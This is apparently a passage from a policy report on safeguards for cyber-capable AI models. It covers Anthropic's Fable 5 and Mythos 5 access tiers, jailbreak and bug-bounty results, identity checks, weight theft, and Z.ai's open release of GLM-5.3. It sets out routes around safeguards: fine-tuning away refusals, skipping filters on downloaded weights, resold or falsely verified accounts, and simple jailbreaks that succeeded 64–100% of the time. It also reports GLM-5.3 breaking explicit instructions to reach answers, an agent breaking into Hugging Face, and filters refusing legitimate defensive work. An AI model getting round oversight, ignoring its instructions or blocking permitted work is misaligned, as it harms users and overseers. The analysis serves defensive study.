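A separate classifier gives some protection when customers fine-tune a model, because their training doesn't change the classifier. The provider can still check a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests. But the classifier was trained on answers from ordinary models, and a customised model may word its answers differently. The probe is more vulnerable, because fine-tuning changes the activations it measures. In Anthropic's final design, the probe's output determines which exchanges get a closer check, so a provider that offered fine-tuning would have to retest the probe on each customised model and perhaps retrain it. The provider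 could also test each customised model before deploying it, and offer fine-tuning only to customers whose identity it has verified.

### The same filter with open weights

If Anthropic published a model together with its probe and classifier, the classifier would be a second model in a separate file, and the probe would be a short list of numbers. Neither could stop an answer by itself, because the software that runs the model has to compare the score with the threshold and cut off the text. As with any external filter, whoever downloads the model could use software that skips this step.

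If the provider published the filter, it could no longer log failed attempts on downloaded copies, ban the accounts responsible or repair the filter for everyone. Publishing it might also weaken the hosted service, because an attacker could practise on a downloaded copy and then use whatever worked against the hosted version.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest tying the filter more closely to the model, for example by training the model itself to resist disguised exchanges. Part of the protection would then be in the weights and would be included when someone downloads them, but an attacker could try to remove it by fine-tuning, as with refusal training.

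Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but the UK AI Security Institute found that breaking an open-weight model took about as long as breaking a poorly defended hosted one. Hosting a model makes strong filters possible, but the provider still has to build and update them.

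## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model behind two levels of access

A filter that treats all customers alike blocks honest security testers along with criminals. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to avoid this by selling one model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has strict filters on dangerous subjects. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer filters, and Anthropic offers it only to customers it has vetted.

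### From a restricted preview to a public model

At first Anthropic restricted access to the whole model. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release, so it offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Glasswing began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On June 2 it added 150 more, some of them in power, water and healthcare.

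A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and let Glasswing members upgrade to Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this was fast, because less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Anthropic says it spent those months strengthening the safeguards, and admits that it made them stricter than it would like.

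Fable's filters screen for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of leading AI models. The cyber filter follows the two-stage design of the latest Constitutional Classifiers. On most interfaces, the service passes a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of refusing it. The service also tells the user about the switch.

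### What the fallback withholds

The fallback is only useful to the extent that Opus 4.8 is less dangerous than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models compares the two on several hacking tests, with Mythos 5's safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a working exploit for a known Firefox flaw | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| Crashed an open-source program without hints about the flaw | 61.5% | 80.0% |
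| Reproduced a flaw from a description, on one try | 78.1% | 83.8% |

On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 needs about 1.1 attempts per working exploit and Opus 4.8 needs about 11. Attacking the real browser would be harder, because the test left out some of its defences. The two models are much closer at finding flaws. The capability Anthropic keeps from the public is therefore mostly the ability to turn a flaw into an attack.

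On another exploit-writing test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. When Anthropic set the filters to block requests instead of passing them on, Fable made no progress on its cyber tests.

The fallback covers most biology and chemistry requests, whereas Anthropic's earlier filters covered a narrow set of weapons questions. Anthropic is no longer sure that the narrow set is enough. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also found that Mythos-class models, without any training for the task, could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models could.

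### Outside tests of the filters

Anthropic said it wanted the cyber filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but it did not expect them to be unbreakable. It gave outside testers hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would be due to the filters and not to the model's inability to do the task.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
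|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single hacking questions |
| AISI | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some multi-step tasks, but no reliable success on long ones |
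| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's filters | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |

The bounty figures are less impressive than they look. Public participants averaged about 36 seconds per attempt, and most of the testing was on a different model. They also had no API access, which limited how much they could automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it completed 5% of a set of mostly simple tasks on Fable, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their ordinary safeguards.

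The results from AISI and Trajectory Labs are more informative because those testers had more skill and better tools. At the hypothetical wage of $200 an hour used for earlier jailbreaks, five eight-hour days would cost $8,000, and Trajectory Labs had already done some of the work on an older version of the filters. The work produced help with a few tasks but not a universal jailbreak. AISI warns against comparing its times with those for other models because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

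According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours testing the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The hacker and Anthropic had no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

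### The June order

A similar disagreement took both models off the market. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it issued the June 12 order barring foreign nationals from using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's directive. According to Tom's Hardware, the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff.

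Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon method revealed no unusual capability. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic was losing sales and had an interest in this conclusion, but its account is specific enough for others to check.

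Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, and government researchers at CAISI tested it. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging by honest users. On June 26 the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

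### A scale for jailbreaks

After the order, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's draft scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- On how many kinds of task does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

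The combined score gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

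The Amazon method would probably also be rated CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale measures marginal risk, so it has the same weakness as Moonshot's standard for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A jailbreak's severity rating falls whenever another company releases an equally capable model, even though the jailbreak still gives an attacker the same help.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks of Fable. It promised to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms that a report is in the most severe class.

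### Complaints about blocked work

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
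| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, reading security logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic blocks part of the third category as a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter will probably reach only low-risk material. Fable's margin was wider than any earlier model's.

In early data, the filters diverted requests in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's weapons filter had refused 0.05% of traffic in December 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, but the filters clearly affected far more users. The burden fell largely on security staff and biologists. Mark Lambert of the security firm ArmorCode told SecurityBrief US, "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His firm had just joined Anthropic's verification programme and had an interest in praising it, but the complaint is common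 among security companies.

Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, says that every user may now look for flaws in source code. Relaxing this rule is sensible because weaker models were already nearly as good at the task. The company also reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch and no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the highest level on its scale, so that statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

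On November 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions, which again share one underlying model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early testing and that Anthropic considers its protection no weaker than the previous model's. Either a more accurate filter or a looser one could block fewer requests, so only attacks on the new version can test Anthropic's claim.

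### How customers qualify for Mythos

Besides Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program for individual professionals and companies. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on October 6 that it would have three tiers, all with access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the details:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
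|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The KYC process works as follows:

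1. An owner or administrator applies for the whole organisation, or an individual applies alone.
2. The applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes the security work. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also provide evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence in public registries and usually does not accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.
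4. The organisation attests to its own security measures. For the two higher tiers, these include background checks on staff.
5. Anthropic decides. It reviews every Specialized application together with the US government.
6. An administrator assigns access to staff, except on the smaller plans, where it applies automatically.
7. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and people review conversations that its software flags.
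8. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. Serving outside customers without approval is also grounds for removal.

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

The weak point is that Anthropic verifies the applicant but not the colleagues who use the same account, and it relies on their employer's word for the background checks. If the government repeated the June order, Anthropic might know the nationality of the administrator who applied but not of everyone else on the account.

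The programme has greatly widened access to Mythos. In April, only about 50 participants had it. Under the October rules, an independent bug hunter with a paid plan could apply for Mythos 5.1 and hope for a decision within days. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who, under the earlier, simpler version of the programme, had approval by the afternoon after Claude's filters blocked a request that morning.

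### OpenAI's version

On April 30, two weeks after Anthropic's programme began, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to AppSec Santa. OpenAI sells the cyber version under a separate name, whereas Anthropic applies different filters to one model. If OpenAI made its version more permissive by further training, the difference is in the weights, and OpenAI has a second set of weights to protect, one more useful to a thief than the original.

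The results published so far do not show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted model is more dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a hacking benchmark and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but the two scores come from different tasks.

### Resold accounts and false identities

An approved customer can resell access or share it with people Anthropic would reject. The simplest defence is a limit on users. If an organisation exceeds the limit for the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic also requires separate approval for each service a customer builds on Mythos. It does not yet approve products that let outsiders write their own prompts, since those would amount to resale.

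Defense Access is easier to abuse because it has no default limit on users, and on a Team plan it covers every member. A reseller could pass off customers as employees. Anthropic would then have to notice from the prompts that the work no longer matches what the reseller described in its application, which is difficult because legitimate security teams also work on many different systems.

Applicants could also use forged documents to gain access. Checking a selfie against a photo ID makes it harder to use somebody else's passport, and the name on each piece of evidence has to match the applicant's. Anthropic uses the identity company Persona for these checks and can ban accounts that fail them, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. A criminal may find it easier to take over an approved account than to invent a convincing security firm. From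 December 15, 2026, Anthropic will therefore require users in every tier to use login methods that resist phishing and to give up long-lived API keys, which a thief could copy and use elsewhere.

None of this stops a dishonest employee of a real company, who doesn't need forged documents. The main protection in that case is the record of what the employee did. In the cost formula for hosted models, verification raises *k*, the time and money needed to get a new account, from a few minutes of work to whatever it takes to get a new identity or a new company. It also makes arrest more likely.

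### Training another model on the outputs

A competitor can copy some of Fable's abilities without access to the weights by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. Anthropic says it has previously identified large-scale attempts to do this by developers of competing models in authoritarian countries, though its launch announcement gave no numbers. When a request to Fable looks like part of such an attempt, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, now answers it instead.

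The cyber filters keep answers about exploits out of the copier's training data, but the copier can still collect ordinary programming work. Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at writing exploits even though Moonshot had removed security data from its training, so a model trained on Fable's harmless answers might also improve at it. Its developer could then publish the weights without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

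A provider has to look for patterns across many accounts to detect copying, because each prompt may look harmless on its own. The 30-day record helps with this. But if the copier spreads its requests over enough resold or false accounts, every account may look like an ordinary programmer's.

### What would remain after a theft

Theft of the weights would remove almost all the safeguards described so far, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights and the classifiers, identity checks and logs are all outside them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so any account of what would follow one is partly conjecture.

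The stolen model would still refuse many crude requests. In tests covering 16 subjects and seven languages, Mythos 5 without its classifiers gave a harmless response to 97.1% of single harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable with its classifiers on. Nearly all the protection against ordinary harmful requests therefore comes from refusal training, which would still work if a thief ran the file unmodified.

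That would be little obstacle to a hacker. Mythos 5's refusal training did not stop it from writing its Firefox exploits when the external safeguards were off. A thief could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as researchers have done with every open-weight model in TamperBench. Anthropic's system cards also mention "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it uses for testing and which have no safeguards for a thief to remove.

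Data filtering would be more useful against a thief, at least for biology, because the thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. But filtering conflicts with Anthropic's product, since biologists and security professionals pay for Mythos because the knowledge is in the weights. If Anthropic instead kept the biology knowledge in a separate database for vetted biologists, a thief would need both the model and the database. There is no obvious equivalent for hacking, because so much of the ability comes from general programming skill.

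Selling one model at two levels of access makes the security of the weights more important, because every improvement to Mythos would also make stolen weights more capable, however strict Fable's filters are.

### Privacy, small defenders and the provider's power

Honest customers also give up some privacy to use Mythos. They must hand over identity documents, and Anthropic by default keeps their conversations for 30 days, even when they use the model through another company's cloud. A security team's prompts may describe flaws it has not yet fixed, so these records would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic says it does not train models on the data, logs every time staff view it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It plans to let some organisations keep the data in their own storage, where Anthropic's software would check it. Some customers are already exempt from retention,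 which protects their privacy but leaves less evidence if they misuse the model.

In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester expects identity checks to improve security but warns that they may make AI services harder to access and use.

Small defenders have more trouble qualifying than large ones. A penetration-testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A self-employed tester cannot get Red Team Access. Anthropic has tried to compensate with two measures announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It put Mythos into Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and started a $35 million fund for open-source software. But Claude Security is for Enterprise customers, so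 it does little for a small company that cannot afford that plan.

The arrangement also gives Anthropic a good deal of power over who can defend themselves with the best tools. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons for turning an organisation down, including the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but Anthropic alone judges them for the two lower tiers, and it judges them with the US government for the highest tier. A foreign electricity company that wants the strongest testing tools therefore needs the cooperation of both Anthropic and US officials.

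A company may be tempted to use this power for other ends. In the first days of Fable 5, Anthropic had the model give less effective help to people developing leading AI models, without telling them. After researchers objected, the company apologised and made the limit visible, according to the programmer and blogger Willison, who cites a story in *Wired*. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up AI development by less careful companies. The limit also hinders its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

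## GLM-5.3, guarded while hosted and then published

Anthropic can keep adjusting Fable's filters because it has never published the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu AI, put similar protections around its GLM-5.3 model, then published the weights eleven days later. Several outside groups tested the published version, and their results are fairly direct evidence of how much protection remained.

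### What GLM-5.2 already allowed

Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had been open-weight since its release on June 16. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding any filters, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It first sent the model 30 openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model ten exploit-writing tasks without any malicious framing, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused.

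The refusals therefore depended largely on how someone described the work, and an attacker can describe it however they like. CAISI also left the refusal training in place, so the results understate what an attacker could get.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI safety, got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI's biology results were slightly more favourable to Z.ai, with GLM-5.2 answering sensitive questions more often than US models but less often than other Chinese models.

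Even when a model complies with an attacker's requests, how much it helps depends on its skill, and GLM-5.2 was mediocre at writing exploits. CAISI measured this skill with ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets points for each step towards making V8 run code that the model supplies. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Security researchers were already worried that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as leading US models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

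### Eleven days behind filters

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company used software to screen risky requests, monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme and gave selected partners access first. It promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards.

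Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release. Concordia AI has worked with Z.ai on risk management, so it is not an independent observer, but the delay was still a change from GLM-5.2.

The testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai also published scores on three hacking tests:

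| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws in V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed out of 869, longer time limit | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 |

These figures come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, which labels the last column Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws and well behind it at exploiting them. Nearly all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 was in exploitation.

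The last row is only a rough comparison. Z.ai adjusted the time limit for how fast each model produces text instead of using clock time, and the US models' results came from other testers, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from post-training. Z.ai wrote in the model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up this training. Moonshot had a similar experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it had removed its security tasks. Z.ai, by contrast, had its model practise hacking in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The improvement was therefore at least partly deliberate, even if its size surprised Z.ai.

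### What survived the download

Z.ai published the weights on August 25, three days before its own deadline. The table compares the protections before and after.

| Protection | On Z.ai's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests | Z.ai's software checks them | None, unless the user adds it |
| Monitoring | Z.ai can watch the model's work | Z.ai sees nothing |
| Trusted access | Z.ai verifies users of sensitive functions | Anyone can download the weights without applying |
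| Refusal training | In the weights | In the weights, until someone removes it |

Only the refusal training remained after publication, and it did little to prevent hacking. When the security company Irregular gave the official release 13 attack scenarios, the model refused none of them. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the published model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary and contrasts them with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

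The model did not refuse hacking tasks like Irregular's, so for those tasks *R*, the one-off cost of removing a safeguard, was close to zero from the first day. An attacker needed only somewhere to run the model.

Reports disagree about GLM-5.3's size. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion parameters for the base model, SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* puts it in the 744-billion class, and the model card lists 753 billion. DeepLearning.AI gives 320 billion and an MIT licence, a standard licence with almost no restrictions, but 320 billion is the size of a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai published under that licence. The assessments of hacking ability concern the larger model.

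The larger model's files take up about 756 gigabytes, according to the Hugging Face listing for *GLM-5.3*. Loading them would take ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 35 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many companies own that much hardware, and anyone with a credit card can rent it. Within days, users had posted compressed copies. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would roughly halve the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

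GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which noze describes as almost identical to MIT's apart from one clause. Under that clause, a company that sells access to hosted models and has annual revenue above $10 billion, including its affiliates' revenue, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. The clause covers the largest cloud companies, which are probably the hosts best able to monitor their customers. Smaller hosts and private users need no review, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

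### Four assessments of the published model

CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all published results within about six weeks.

| Tester | Test | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 17 | ExploitBench, best of three attempts at each task | About 9.8 of 16 points on average |
| Anthropic, September 29 | Developing working attacks on software flaws | 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview |
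| Anthropic, September 29 | Getting past the safeguards with simple techniques | 64% to 100% of attempts |
| Irregular, late October | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Three completed at least once |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October 30 | ExploitBench, one attempt at each task | 8.34 of 16 points on average |

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and estimated that it trailed leading US systems by around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

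The Japanese test nearly led to the opposite conclusion. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points in the first run, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit to the scoring tool. The institute changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it passes earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

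A developer that made the same mistake while assessing marginal risk could have concluded that its new model was harmless. The institute did not establish which of the three changes mattered most. It warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not prove that the model lacks it, because users of an open-weight model can change those conditions.

After the correction, the results from different testers agreed well. Z.ai's own score of 54.4% equals 8.7 points, and the three published percentages for GLM-5.2 were 21.0%, 21.4% and 24.4%. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of exploit on eight of the 41 tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. On seven of those eight, GLM-5.3 made V8 run code that the model chose.

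All 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in usage fees, or about $17 each. Divided among only the eight best results, the total is about $85 per result. These figures apply to laboratory conditions, however. The institute tested V8 alone, without the other defences of a real browser, and every flaw was already public, so the model may have seen descriptions or even exploits during training.

Irregular found direct evidence of this kind of memory in a separate test that asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the testers examined. Scores on familiar software may therefore exaggerate the model's ability to find flaws in unfamiliar programs. Memory of known flaws would still help an attacker who targets organisations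 that are slow to install patches.

Irregular's 13 attack scenarios were closer to real attacks because they drew on actual incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out dependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios, moving between machines and extracting the target data in each. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The leading hosted models were still far ahead, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

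Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, tested the safeguards most directly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts in simulated tests, and that the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells restricted access to Mythos, so it has a commercial interest in showing that restriction works and that an unrestricted rival is dangerous.

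The finding of low resistance is still credible, because Irregular encountered no refusals and CAISI had encountered none from GLM-5.2 on similar tasks. The comparison with Claude is harder to check, because Anthropic chose both the attacks and the models. Even at the lowest bypass rate, an attacker would need only 1.6 attempts on average to succeed.

*Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview, the April model. At a 12% success rate, an attacker needs about eight attempts per working exploit, and at 14% about seven. Mythos 5 was already considerably better than either model.

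### Z.ai's case for small defenders

Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed-model companies. It also started Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected open-source projects and gives some of them access to the model.

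The best-known example of defensive use involves GLM-5.2. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Guardrails kept US models from helping the company investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and benefits from their popularity, but it also had an urgent practical reason to use one.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports a milder version of the same problem at DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a team's request for a security scan of OpenWorker, a program the team was working on, and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the team's security requests. Anthropic's later versions allow more of this work, so these complaints are partly out of date. They still support Z.ai's main point that when a filter cannot tell defenders from attackers, it does the most harm to defenders who have no time to apply for an exemption.

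Z.ai reports that its partners found 2,436 flaws, which is further evidence of defensive value, especially because some are in the Linux kernel. But the partners found them while access to the model was controlled, so they do not show that publishing the weights was necessary. Hugging Face's experience is stronger evidence for publication, because the company could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's approval. A defender that runs published weights can also keep details of its unpatched flaws on its own machines.

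GLM-5.3 also poses risks for defenders. Irregular explicitly told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did to reach the right answer. A small team might give such an agent access to its systems without having enough staff to check what it does. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy.

### The rise in attacks that autumn

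The first month after publication brought little sign of harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, used this as evidence that the danger of open models had been exaggerated. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview without much visible effect. If Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in risk.

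Over the next few weeks, companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability.

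Lambert also described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find flaws and chain them into a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The attacker would still have to attract victims to the site, so Lambert treats the exploit as one step of several. But the experiment addresses one weakness of the laboratory tests by targeting a complete browser rather than V8 alone.

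On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

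The timing fits GLM-5.3, whose weights were published a week before September, but it also fits other explanations. GLM-5.2 and several other cheap open models were already available, and GLM-5.2 would have helped with ordinary attacks without refusing. The attacks were of familiar kinds, so many probably did not need the exploit-writing skill that set GLM-5.3 apart. Resold access results from failed account checks on hosted models, and no decision about open weights would have prevented it.

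Some incidents happened too early to have resulted from the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. In the week of the model's launch, the security firm Dream reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but nobody outside Z.ai and its partners could have had the weights then. "Black October" is a poor measure of harm because a disclosed flaw is not an attack, and many disclosures came from people trying to get flaws fixed.

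GLM-5.3 was downloaded more than 400,000 times in a month, so some attackers probably used it. The public evidence does not show how many did, or whether there would have been fewer attacks without it. Better evidence may be slow to appear, because Z.ai has no logs from private copies and investigators would have to find traces of the model on a machine the attacker used. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports that attackers ran an open-weight model in a hijacked cloud account. In such a case, the only evidence may be held by the victim, who also pays for the computing.

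### How long the ability stayed guarded

There are several ways to estimate the delay between a guarded hosted ability and its open equivalent:

| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 with leading US systems, according to CAISI | Around 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, from the April 7 announcement to publication of the weights | 4.6 months |
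| GLM-5.3 with the best closed models, on Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

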